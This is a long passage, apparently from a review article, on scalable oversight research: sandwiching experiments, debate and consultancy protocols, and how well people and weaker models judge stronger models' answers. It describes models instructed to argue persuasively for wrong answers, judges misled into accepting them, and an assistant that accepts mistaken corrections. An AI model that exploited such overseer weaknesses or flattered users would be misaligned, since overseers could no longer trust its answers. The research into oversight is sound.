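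Poor calibration is often easier to fix than poor discrimination. Someone who is always 20 points too confident can subtract 20 points, but no such adjustment can help someone who is equally confident in right and wrong answers tell them apart. Models assessing their own abilities can also discriminate despite poor calibration. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chance of success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail.

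*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured both abilities in people. Participants read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Their average AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60 for all three models tested, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini. The models' internal probabilities for their answers had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information that the explanations didn't convey. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

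The researchers also wrote explanations that expressed different levels of confidence, such as "I am not sure". When they analyzed only the responses where this wording matched the model's internal confidence, both calibration and discrimination improved, but people's own final answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. The participants knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one, and unlike Marvin's overseers, they had no compute button. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, when people rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

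### Predicting a decision and making one

If an overseer needs to know when a model is reliable, testing whether people can predict its behavior may be a poor substitute for testing whether they can oversee it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared the two kinds of test using a simulated AI that judged whether a meal's fat content was above a given percentage. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed photographs of four similar meals or listed the main ingredients it had recognized.

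In the prediction test, 183 people saw a photograph of a meal, its true fat content and an explanation, then predicted the AI's decision. In a separate experiment, 65 people saw a photograph, the AI's decision and an explanation, then made their own decision.

| Task | Accuracy with similar meals | Accuracy with ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the AI's decision | 64% | 64% |
| Make own decision when the AI is right | 78% | 81% |
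| Make own decision when the AI is wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction test gave no reason to prefer either explanation, but people corrected significantly more of the AI's mistakes when they saw similar meals. Most still preferred and trusted the AI that listed ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

They suggest that prediction forces people to study an explanation, whereas someone making their own decision can ignore it. In a smaller study, 11 people thought aloud while making decisions with the AI. Most preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction test, perhaps because talking through their reasoning made them pay more attention. But the two main experiments also differed in what people knew. People making predictions knew the true fat content but not the AI's decision, while people making decisions knew the AI's decision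 but not the fat content.

The prediction test may also have been a weak measure of what people knew about the AI. Participants could see the true fat content, so they could have scored about 75% by always predicting that the AI would be right, but they scored 64%. They scored only about 40% on items where the explanation contained mistakes, which implies about 72% on the rest. Weighting the two sets of items equally would lower the average to 56%.

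The Marvin game suggests that prediction tests can also underrate people who oversee a model well. Participants learned when to override Marvin without learning how it identified defects. If the researchers had asked them to predict its verdict on a new object, they might have done no better than guessing. Two explanations that lead to equal prediction scores may therefore not be equally good for oversight.

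Testing people on aided decisions also has a problem, because their scores depend partly on how well they know the task. In an earlier study, people who were taught about GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses gave no more correct answers with its help afterwards. Stringham and colleagues repeated the lesson with 20 people and asked whether they would use the AI for each question, without requiring them to answer it. After the lesson, 18 of the 20 were better at anticipating when the model would fail. Some had probably learned to avoid the model even on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Participants in sandwiching experiments might also learn an assistant's weaknesses without learning the subject.

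The result is encouraging but preliminary. The study had no control group, everyone saw the same questions before and after the lesson, and the participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends. The lesson also made participants less accurate on some subjects. Accuracy rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because people applied the lesson's warnings to questions where they weren't relevant.

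Teaching people how a model works may not help them oversee it. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI assistant that sometimes suggested sentences with planted spelling or grammar mistakes. Everyone first watched a video on how to use the assistant, and in half of the conditions it also explained how the assistant worked. People who saw the explanation understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. They also tended to accept a higher proportion of the flawed suggestions. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much. Most participants could have recognized the mistakes from their own knowledge of English if they had checked.

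## Sandwiching experiments: non-experts supervising a more knowledgeable model

Someone overseeing a model may have to check legal or medical advice without knowing anything about the subject. In 2021, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to study this situation with existing models. Researchers pick a task on which a model knows more than most people but less than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model, and experts check the result. The design is called *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

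*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) explains the design with one of Cotra's examples. A language model was trained on far more medical research than any doctor has read, along with a lot of outdated research and bad advice from social media. People with no medical training must get it to give only appropriate advice. They may question the model, retrain it, or compare its answers to differently worded questions, but they may not ask a doctor or consult the medical literature. Once they are satisfied, doctors compare the advice with what the model produces under the doctors' own supervision. If the non-experts fall short, the researchers change the method and try again. They hope to find a method that works the first time, because nobody will be able to check the result once models are more knowledgeable than the best experts.

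A sandwiching experiment scores the final answers, so it tests how well the non-experts judge what is correct. Researchers therefore have to compare the score with what the non-experts would get by using prior knowledge and deferring to the model, without checking anything.

### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using answer keys in place of experts. The four-option questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of short stories of about 5,000 words. These stories usually take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question, while the model had the whole story in its conversation.

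The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. Each task had five participants, who answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. Working alone, one participant scored 84% on MMLU, where the other four averaged 57%, and another scored 89% on QuALITY, where the other four averaged 49%. Both also beat the model's best result, so they weren't non-experts in the sense the design requires, and the researchers excluded them. This was reasonable, but it removed the two people the model was least likely to help. The table gives the results for the remaining four in each group.

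| | MMLU | QuALITY with time limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, after five example questions | 61.9% | not tested |
| Model, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of people alone | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Weighted vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

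On both tasks, people using the model beat the model's best result by about ten points and beat their own unaided scores by more. They were also overconfident. On 84 of the MMLU questions, their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right.

Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each question to help them learn which strategies worked, but acknowledge that this removes a central difficulty of oversight, since an overseer who doesn't know the answer would have no answer key. Participants' accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, though they may have learned something useful from the feedback on the first few.

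### What participants learned about the model

Participants saw an answer key after every question, so they could learn when the assistant was reliable. On MMLU, they came to trust its facts but distrust its long chains of reasoning and especially its arithmetic. One participant noticed that it could do calculus despite being poor at arithmetic, which few people would expect from experience with students.

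They also found ways to check answers without knowing the subject. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation each time, and looked for inconsistencies. Others asked for definitions and specific facts before asking for the answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them too early. On QuALITY, participants asked for a quotation and searched for it in the story. This is a good way to detect invented quotations, but a real one may not support the model's answer.

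The assistant readily accepted corrections, including mistaken ones, so a participant with a wrong idea could hear it repeated back. Nobody used the assistant without these techniques for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much the techniques helped.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

A much simpler strategy could also have beaten both the people and the model. A participant answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answer to all the others. Suppose people know a share *q* of the answers and guess among four options on the rest. Their unaided accuracy is then *q* + (1 − *q*)/4. On MMLU this was 57.2%, which gives a *q* of about 0.43. If the model is right on 57.2% of the questions they don't know, their score with its help is:

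0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.756

The actual score was 75.4%. On QuALITY, *q* is about 0.31. The next table shows the same calculation for the different ways of prompting the model.

| Where the deferred answers come from | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Model, asked directly | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| Model, after five example questions | 78.3% | not tested |
| Model, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 80.4% | 77.3% |
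| Actual score of people with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

This strategy could therefore account for the whole MMLU result without anyone checking the model's reasoning. It falls about five points short of the QuALITY result, unless participants got better answers from the model than direct questioning produced. The calculation doesn't show that anyone used the strategy.

It also depends on some generous assumptions. People must know which answers they know. They must either know an answer or have no idea, whereas real people can often rule out an option or two, which would make *q* smaller than 0.43. And the model must be as accurate on the questions people don't know as on the ones they do. To see how much this last assumption matters, it helps to write the score another way:

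score = model's accuracy + share of questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong

If the model were right on 70% of the MMLU questions that people knew, the second term would be 0.43 × 0.30, or about 13 points, and the score would drop to 70%.

The second term also shrinks as models improve. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time, people still know 43% of the answers, and their knowledge is unrelated to the model's errors. They can then raise accuracy by at most about two percentage points, because they would accept every mistake on the other 57% of questions.

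In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) measured how often people are right when a model is wrong. They gave people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini questions about specialist knowledge, factual claims, long texts and deception. The model answered 68.9% correctly, and a majority vote of people answered 49.9% correctly. The majority was right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, whereas independent errors would have produced 15.5%. A perfect rule for choosing between the two answers would therefore have scored 77.8%. The researchers' rule, which relied on confidence, scored 69.3%, because the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

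Xu and colleagues also took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from accepting good suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong.

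### What the transcripts reveal

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the transcripts of the 2022 experiment for signs of the answer-or-defer strategy, which requires no conversation when participants know the answer and only a short one when they defer. On MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one. They did best when they sent none. The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports a larger difference in a replication with a stronger model (3.6 messages before right answers and 5.8 before wrong ones). On QuALITY, conversation length made no difference.

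The MMLU pattern fits the answer-or-defer strategy, but it would also appear if participants talked to the model longer about harder questions. They would get more of those questions wrong even if they cross-examined the model skilfully. The transcripts make answer-or-defer more plausible, but they don't rule out the techniques that participants described.

Recchia and colleagues say the strategy wouldn't have been useful on QuALITY because nobody had time to read the story. This seems too strong, because people alone scored 48.6%, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so they must have found some of the answers in five minutes. They could have deferred to the model on the others, though searching the story would have left less time to question the model.

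If four people mostly copy the same model, they will make the same mistakes, and voting won't help much. In Bowman and colleagues' results, voting added 8.8 points on MMLU when people worked alone but only 2.6 when they had the model. On QuALITY, it added 1.4 points without the model and 9.2 with it. This suggests more copying on MMLU and more independent checking on QuALITY, but the evidence is weak because there were only four people per task.

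### Questions that people couldn't answer themselves

Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary study with questions on which prior knowledge would help little. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. The instructions recommended the techniques that participants in the 2022 experiment had found useful.

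Before talking to the model, people were right 55% of the time. With two options per question, this implies that they knew about 10% of the answers and guessed the rest. If they answered only the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others, they would score 77.5%, barely more than the 75% they could get by always deferring.

Half of the participants only talked to the model and scored 69%, significantly below the model's 75%. The other half could also read the model's arguments for both options and scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

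Participants caught some of the model's errors, which these averages don't show. They reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, so there was no mistake left to catch. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. But the reported scores imply that participants were right only about 82% of the time when the model's direct answer was right. Since right direct answers were three times as common as wrong ones, participants lost more right answers than they gained.

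Reading arguments for both options helped when the model was wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance. Looking for contradictions is less promising as a long-term method because it won't expose a model that is consistently mistaken or good at deception.

### Research that made people more confident

In the main study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and better sources. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions over several weeks. For each question, participants gave an initial probability, read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, and revised the probability. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and gave a final probability. They knew that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and its actual accuracy was 75%.

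Half of the participants also received a list of suggested questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This group scored 73% and the other group 74%, which was not a significant difference. The suggestions may not have been good enough. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right one.

Both groups would have done slightly better by copying GPT-4 every time. Ten other people, who had no AI help and were not part of the randomized comparison, averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study, and another two scored 50% and 58%. Scores varied much less among people who had seen GPT-4's answers, as one would expect if most of them usually followed those answers.

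After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Many reported finding nothing that contradicted the AI. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports existing beliefs.

Some increase in confidence would have been reasonable. Suppose an overseer is 75% confident in each answer, and that research exposes 30% of the wrong answers and none of the right ones. Confidence should then rise to 81% when the overseer finds no problem and fall to zero when an answer is exposed, so average confidence in all the wrong answers should fall to about 57%. Participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, which suggests that they gave too much weight to finding no contradiction. However, the study included only 12 wrong answers, and some may have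 been unusually hard to disprove.

Participants could still tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. Between their first and last estimates, they raised the odds on GPT-4's answer roughly twice as much when it was right as when it was wrong. The accuracy score does not reflect this difference because it records only whether a participant put more than 50% on the correct option.

### Judges who guess what the model would say

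Hiding the model's answer may keep people from relying on it too much. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) cites research in which people relied too much on a model when they saw its answer, but not when they saw only its evidence.

Recchia and colleagues worry that hiding the answer won't be enough if judges can guess it. They call this *implicit consultancy*, by analogy with open consultancy, in which a model argues to a judge for the answer it chose itself. Suppose a company asks its staff to judge whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share the company's goals. The staff can guess the claim without seeing it. They may have watched the model answer hard questions correctly for months, and their employer would probably like the claim to be true. They may therefore believe it before any oversight method can help.

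This is the own-answer strategy in reverse. The judge predicts what the model will say and treats that prediction as the correct answer. Knowing the model better makes the problem worse, because a judge who can predict every answer and trusts the model completely will repeat all its mistakes without seeing any of its output.

Recchia and colleagues haven't tested how strong this effect is. They recommend that researchers include a condition in which judges see the model's answer before the oversight method begins, as a stand-in for the trust judges might bring to a real case. Researchers could also ask judges at the start what they expect the model to say, then check whether their final verdicts tend to match those expectations.

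### Tasks that still fit the design

Sandwiching needs a task that non-experts do badly, a model that does better but still makes mistakes, and an answer key more reliable than the model. Such tasks are getting harder to find. Xu and colleagues had to leave one set of factual questions out of their main analysis because GPT-5-mini was right on 98.3% of them.

One solution is to withhold information from the non-experts. The time limit on QuALITY, for example, keeps them from reading the whole story. People who have read it all can then provide the answer key without any special expertise. This works as long as the model still makes mistakes about the text.

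A sandwiching experiment can also use a task where the non-expert decides what counts as correct. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) studies users who want a website but can't write a professional specification for one. The system divides the specification into small parts and asks the user to choose or rank options for each. Users can also answer that they don't know or don't care. The score is the share of the user's requirements that the finished specification satisfies.

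Deference here means letting a model write the specification without asking the user anything beyond the initial request. Zhou and colleagues tested this with three commercial coding tools:

| Model | Without questions | With structured questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 61.8% |

The questions helped a lot with GPT-5 but very little with Claude. In these tests, a language model played the user, with the full list of requirements in its prompt. Real users may have a much vaguer idea of what they want, so the results could overstate how well the method would work for them.

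Some tasks are too broad for any single expert. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses financial and medical questions that a specialist in one industry or one branch of medicine can't answer alone. Specialists can still give partial feedback, and their combined feedback is enough to estimate a model's accuracy, so the group serves as the top layer of the sandwich.

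### Weaker models in place of non-experts

Experiments with people take weeks, so researchers sometimes use a weaker language model as the non-expert. This is called *artificial sandwiching*. It takes hours, and researchers can also use tasks that are easy for people, as long as the weaker model can't do them.

If a weaker model and a stronger one differ only in ability, and the stronger one always tries to help, the weaker one does best by deferring to it. Researchers then learn little about oversight from the experiment, so they have to give the stronger model a reason to mislead, for example by instructing it to argue for a wrong answer.

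The weaker model must also do badly enough on its own to need help. Recchia and colleagues point out that in an earlier study of debate, more capable judges may have done better just because they could already answer more of the questions. The same problem affects some of the results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which tested people and models on little-known scientific developments before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. GPT-5.2's rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though not by a statistically significant amount. Judges that start at about 85% are hardly non-experts, so their results are weak evidence about overseers who lack the relevant knowledge and a poor guide to how people would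 respond.

### Finding the flaw as well as the answer

Scoring only final answers doesn't show whether an overseer found a mistake or was merely suspicious. Researchers can separate the two by using solutions with known flaws and asking the overseer to name the flaw. Neither deferring to the model nor knowing generally where it tends to fail will help the overseer do this.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets assembled for this purpose, covering subjects such as medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Experts checked long solutions and marked or described the errors in the flawed ones. The researchers asked language models whether each solution was flawed and, if so, what was wrong with it. On one set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at recognizing flawed solutions but worse at identifying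 the first error.

The best model correctly described 80% of the errors in a set of medical solutions, compared with 34% for a single clinician, so an individual expert can't serve as the top layer of the sandwich for that task. But several clinicians worked together on the answer key, so researchers can still use it to test weaker models as overseers. Recchia and colleagues recommend tasks, such as identifying errors in Lojban solutions, on which one model does badly, another does better, and the answer key or an expert does better still. The strongest models they tested date from 2025, so researchers would need to check that newer ones still make enough mistakes.

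Experts or models deliberately wrote some of the flaws in the datasets, and these may differ from the mistakes a model would make by itself or use to deceive someone. A language model also decided whether each description of an error matched the expert's, which could favor certain ways of explaining a mistake.

The hardest set contains arguments that reach the right verdict about a computer program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the flaw in 40% of these arguments and human programmers identified it in 26%, although the experts often disagreed about what the flaw was. An overseer who accepted one of these arguments would get full credit in an ordinary sandwiching experiment, because the final answer is correct.

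## Debate and consultancy experiments

In a typical sandwiching experiment, the model supports its own answer, so a participant can do well just by agreeing with it. Researchers can prevent this by assigning the model an answer to defend, or by having two models defend opposite answers. The overseer in these experiments, called the *judge*, can be a person or an AI model.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. In most experiments, researchers take a question with one right answer and one wrong one, and assign each answer to a different copy of a model. The copies write opening arguments, read each other's, and respond, often for three rounds. A judge then picks an answer. Irving and his colleagues hoped that it would be harder to lie than to refute a lie, so that a model trained to win debates would learn to argue for the truth.

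In *assigned consultancy*, researchers give a single model an answer to argue for, and that answer is wrong half the time. The judge knows which answer the model is defending but not whether it is right, and can usually question the model before deciding. *Open consultancy* is the same except that the model chooses the answer, which makes it closer to ordinary use. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy.

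### What a judge gains by deferring

A judge who always accepts the consultant's answer will score 50% in assigned consultancy, because the consultant is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the same judge will score whatever the model would score by itself. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *r* the share of right answers the judge accepts, and *s* the share of wrong answers the judge rejects. The expected scores are:

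assigned consultancy: (*r* + *s*)/2

open consultancy: *ar* + (1 − *a*)*s*

A judge who always defers has an *r* of 1 and an *s* of 0. A more careful judge might accept 85% of right answers and reject 60% of wrong ones. In assigned consultancy, the careful judge scores 72.5%, while deferring scores 50%. But if the model is right on 84% of questions in open consultancy, the careful judge scores 81%, while deferring scores 84%. Judging beats deferring only if the judge rejects more wrong answers than right ones.

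In a debate, the two models contradict each other, so the judge has no single answer to defer to. A judge who always sided with the first speaker would score 50% if the speaking order were random.

Assigning answers balances the errors, much as error-balanced test sets do for prediction. But the errors are artificial, because the model has to argue for answers it wouldn't give. It may have to defend a wrong answer to an easy question it would have answered correctly, whereas its real mistakes are mostly on hard questions. It may also argue less well for an assigned answer than for one it would give itself.

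### Stories that the judge couldn't read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human debaters to stand in for more capable future models. Twelve of their 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team. The questions came from a hard subset of QuALITY, the reading test used in the first sandwiching experiment. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that software had verified. In 91% of debates, the judge's initial confidence in each answer was between 45% and 55%, so prior knowledge can't have helped much.

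Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 assigned consultancies. The debates were also about a third shorter. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the consultancies started months after the debates and the group of participants changed over time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy.

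In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, on the same kind of question. They had it write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one a model rated most persuasive. To make the comparison fair, they limited every transcript to 900 words and ran each consultancy once for the right answer and once for the wrong one. They also showed AI judges each debate twice, swapping the debaters' order, because these judges tended to favor one position in the order.

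| Judges and experts | Debate | Assigned consultancy | Judge without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% | not tested |
| People judging GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% | not tested |
| People judging GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| AI judging GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The AI judges' 54% in consultancy is close to what they would have scored by always deferring to the consultant or by guessing. Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. These results are good evidence that debate helps judges who are missing information, but a future overseer might have all the information and still not understand it.

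### When the model chooses its side

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each, covering subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. On three tasks, only the debaters could see a source article. On the other six, the judge had the same information as the debaters but was often a weaker model. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged.

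Debate beat assigned consultancy overall, but assigned consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. Debate clearly helped on tasks where the article was hidden from the judge, except with the weakest judge. On the other text tasks, it helped the two middling judges little or not at all, and it made both the weakest and the strongest judges less accurate.

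The researchers then reused their existing consultancies and debates to study what happens when the model chooses its answer. They asked Gemini each question directly and kept only the consultancies in which its assigned answer matched the one it gave. For *open debate*, they labelled the debater defending Gemini's own answer as the protagonist. Gemini's own answer was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions, and 71% of the questions with images.

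In open consultancy, judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. If the model is right 84% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of its answers regardless of whether they are right, the judge will score 0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.1, or about 77%, which is lower than the 84% the judge would score by deferring to the model every time.

Judges followed the model's choice less often in open debate than in open consultancy. They were slightly less accurate when the model was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. Overall accuracy can hide this improvement. For example, a judge who accepts 80% of right answers and rejects 45% of wrong ones scores about 74%, three points less than a judge who accepts 90% of all answers, right or wrong, even though the first judge catches more than four times as many errors. In the experiments, judges were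 more accurate overall with open consultancy than with open debate on the tasks with a hidden article.

Someone who only wants correct answers from this model would do better to accept whatever it says. But if a judge's verdicts are the reward in training, a judge who is equally convinced by right and wrong answers will teach the model to repeat its mistakes. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger described open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes, not to catch its mistakes. One of the paper's researchers replied that they were interested in the feedback a consultant would get during training, which the accuracy of the consultant's answers doesn't measure.

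Kenton and colleagues also found that judges caught fewer errors in open consultancy than in assigned consultancy. They suspect this is because the model makes its own mistakes on harder questions, while assigned errors can occur on any question. If so, assigned consultancy overstates how well judges would catch a model's real mistakes.

In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) had already argued that researchers should use open consultancy as their baseline. In his version, they train the model to be as convincing as possible and let it choose its side. If right answers are even slightly easier to defend, the model should learn to choose them, and people can accept its choices. This could work even if truth is not one of the model's goals. A commenter objected that nothing guarantees right answers are easier to defend in a consultancy. A non-expert might accept a plausible argument that the square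 root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and only a debate would force a choice between them.

Roger also sees a danger in letting the judge learn to trust the model. If the judge rates an answer as more likely to be correct because the model chose it, the judge may end up trusting every answer. The model would then get the maximum reward whatever it said, and training would stop improving it. He recommends that the judge assess each argument as if the model had not chosen which side to argue.

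### Judges who start with the wrong answer

Assigning sides stops judges from scoring well by deferring, but judges who already know the answer can still score well by ignoring the arguments. One solution is to choose judges whose initial beliefs are wrong about half the time.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge whether specific claims were true. GPT-4o played the debaters or the consultant. Debate raised the participants' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while assigned consultancy changed it from 61.4% to 60.0%. However, the two groups were almost equally accurate before the debates, when people with mainstream views judged 64.2% of the claims correctly and skeptics 62.0%. Some claims were awkward for people with mainstream views, such as the claim that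 homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Choosing judges by their general beliefs therefore didn't balance their answers to the specific questions.

But Rahman and colleagues also recorded each judge's first answer, which let them separate the consultancies by whether the consultant agreed with that answer and whether the consultant was right. The table below, calculated from their results, shows how often the judge's final answer matched the consultant's.

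| | Consultant right | Consultant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant supports the judge's first answer | 90% of 135 sessions | 81% of 90 sessions |
| Consultant opposes the judge's first answer | 75% of 83 sessions | 51% of 140 sessions |

If the judges had always deferred to the consultant, every figure would be 100%. If they had never changed their minds, the top row would be 100% and the bottom row 0%. They did some of each, but they also accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, especially when the consultant disagreed with them. The overall rates were 84% for right answers and 63% for wrong ones. If these rates held for a model that chose its own answers and was right 90% of the time, the judges would be correct about 79% of the time, 11 points less than if they always deferred.

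Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of their judges to start with the wrong general belief about the topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate but stayed roughly the same after assigned consultancy (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The rise after debate was statistically significant, but that group started below 50%, so random guessing the second time would also have improved its accuracy. The debate percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people. For a group that size, the 95% confidence interval around 57.6% runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

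A larger sample, which adds the people who read a debate before discussing it in a group, provides better evidence. Judges in this sample were right 61.3% of the time, which more than 200 people would be very unlikely to achieve by guessing. When their confidence was at least 75 out of 100, they were right 74.0% of the time, so they had some idea of when their judgments were likely to be right.

Weaker AI models gained little from debate in most settings. In one experiment, Carro and colleagues told copies of Claude Sonnet 4 what to believe about each topic. The copies' average accuracy only fell from 52% to 51% after a debate. Debate apparently strengthened whichever belief a copy started with, since accuracy rose from 91% to 93% among copies given the right belief and fell from 13% to 8% among those given the wrong one.

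After a consultancy, accuracy moved towards 50% in both groups, from 92% to 75% in one and from 11% to 21% in the other. One would expect this if the judges sometimes deferred to a consultant that was wrong half the time. Not every model responded the same way. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50% to 60% after debates, improving in both groups.

### A critic that is free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had models argue only for answers they would give themselves. A *proposer* wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem, a *critic* said whether it agreed, and a judge decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this debate with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

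With open roles, a judge can again get high accuracy by accepting everything, so Elasky and colleagues used *macro-F1* instead. It is the average of two F1 scores, one for identifying right answers and one for identifying wrong answers. For wrong answers, the score is:

F1 = 2 × wrong answers rejected/(2 × wrong answers rejected + right answers rejected + wrong answers accepted)

The score for right answers uses the same formula with "right" and "wrong" exchanged, and "accepted" and "rejected" exchanged. Here are two judges of a model that gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones:

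| Judge | Accuracy | F1, right answers | F1, wrong answers | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90% | 0.95 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Accepts 72 right answers and rejects 8 wrong ones | 80% | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.66 |

The second judge is less accurate but has a much higher macro-F1, because it can identify wrong answers. Macro-F1 still depends on how often the model is right. If half of the model's answers were wrong, the second judge's macro-F1 would be 0.80, even though it would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Researchers should therefore compare protocols on the same set of answers.

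Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, and made no significant difference in the other two. In those three, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before, so the improvement came mainly from rejecting wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.5 was a partial exception. It had been rejecting too many of Opus 4.6's solutions, and most of its improved verdicts came from accepting right ones.

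The critic's first message provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't close the gap on the programming problems, so the benefit probably didn't come just from using more computation.

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In those pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, so a judge who just copied the critic would have done about as well. Elasky and colleagues' review of the transcripts suggests that the judges weren't merely copying, since they worked through the problem themselves in at least 91% of the correct verdicts reviewed from full debates. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the figure was 82% in consultancies but 31% in debates, because the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead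 of checking it.

Giving judges some deliberately wrong critiques would be a more direct test, because a judge who copied the critic would accept them. With only five pairings, it's also hard to tell whether the critic's advantage explains the difference or the more successful models were more capable in general.

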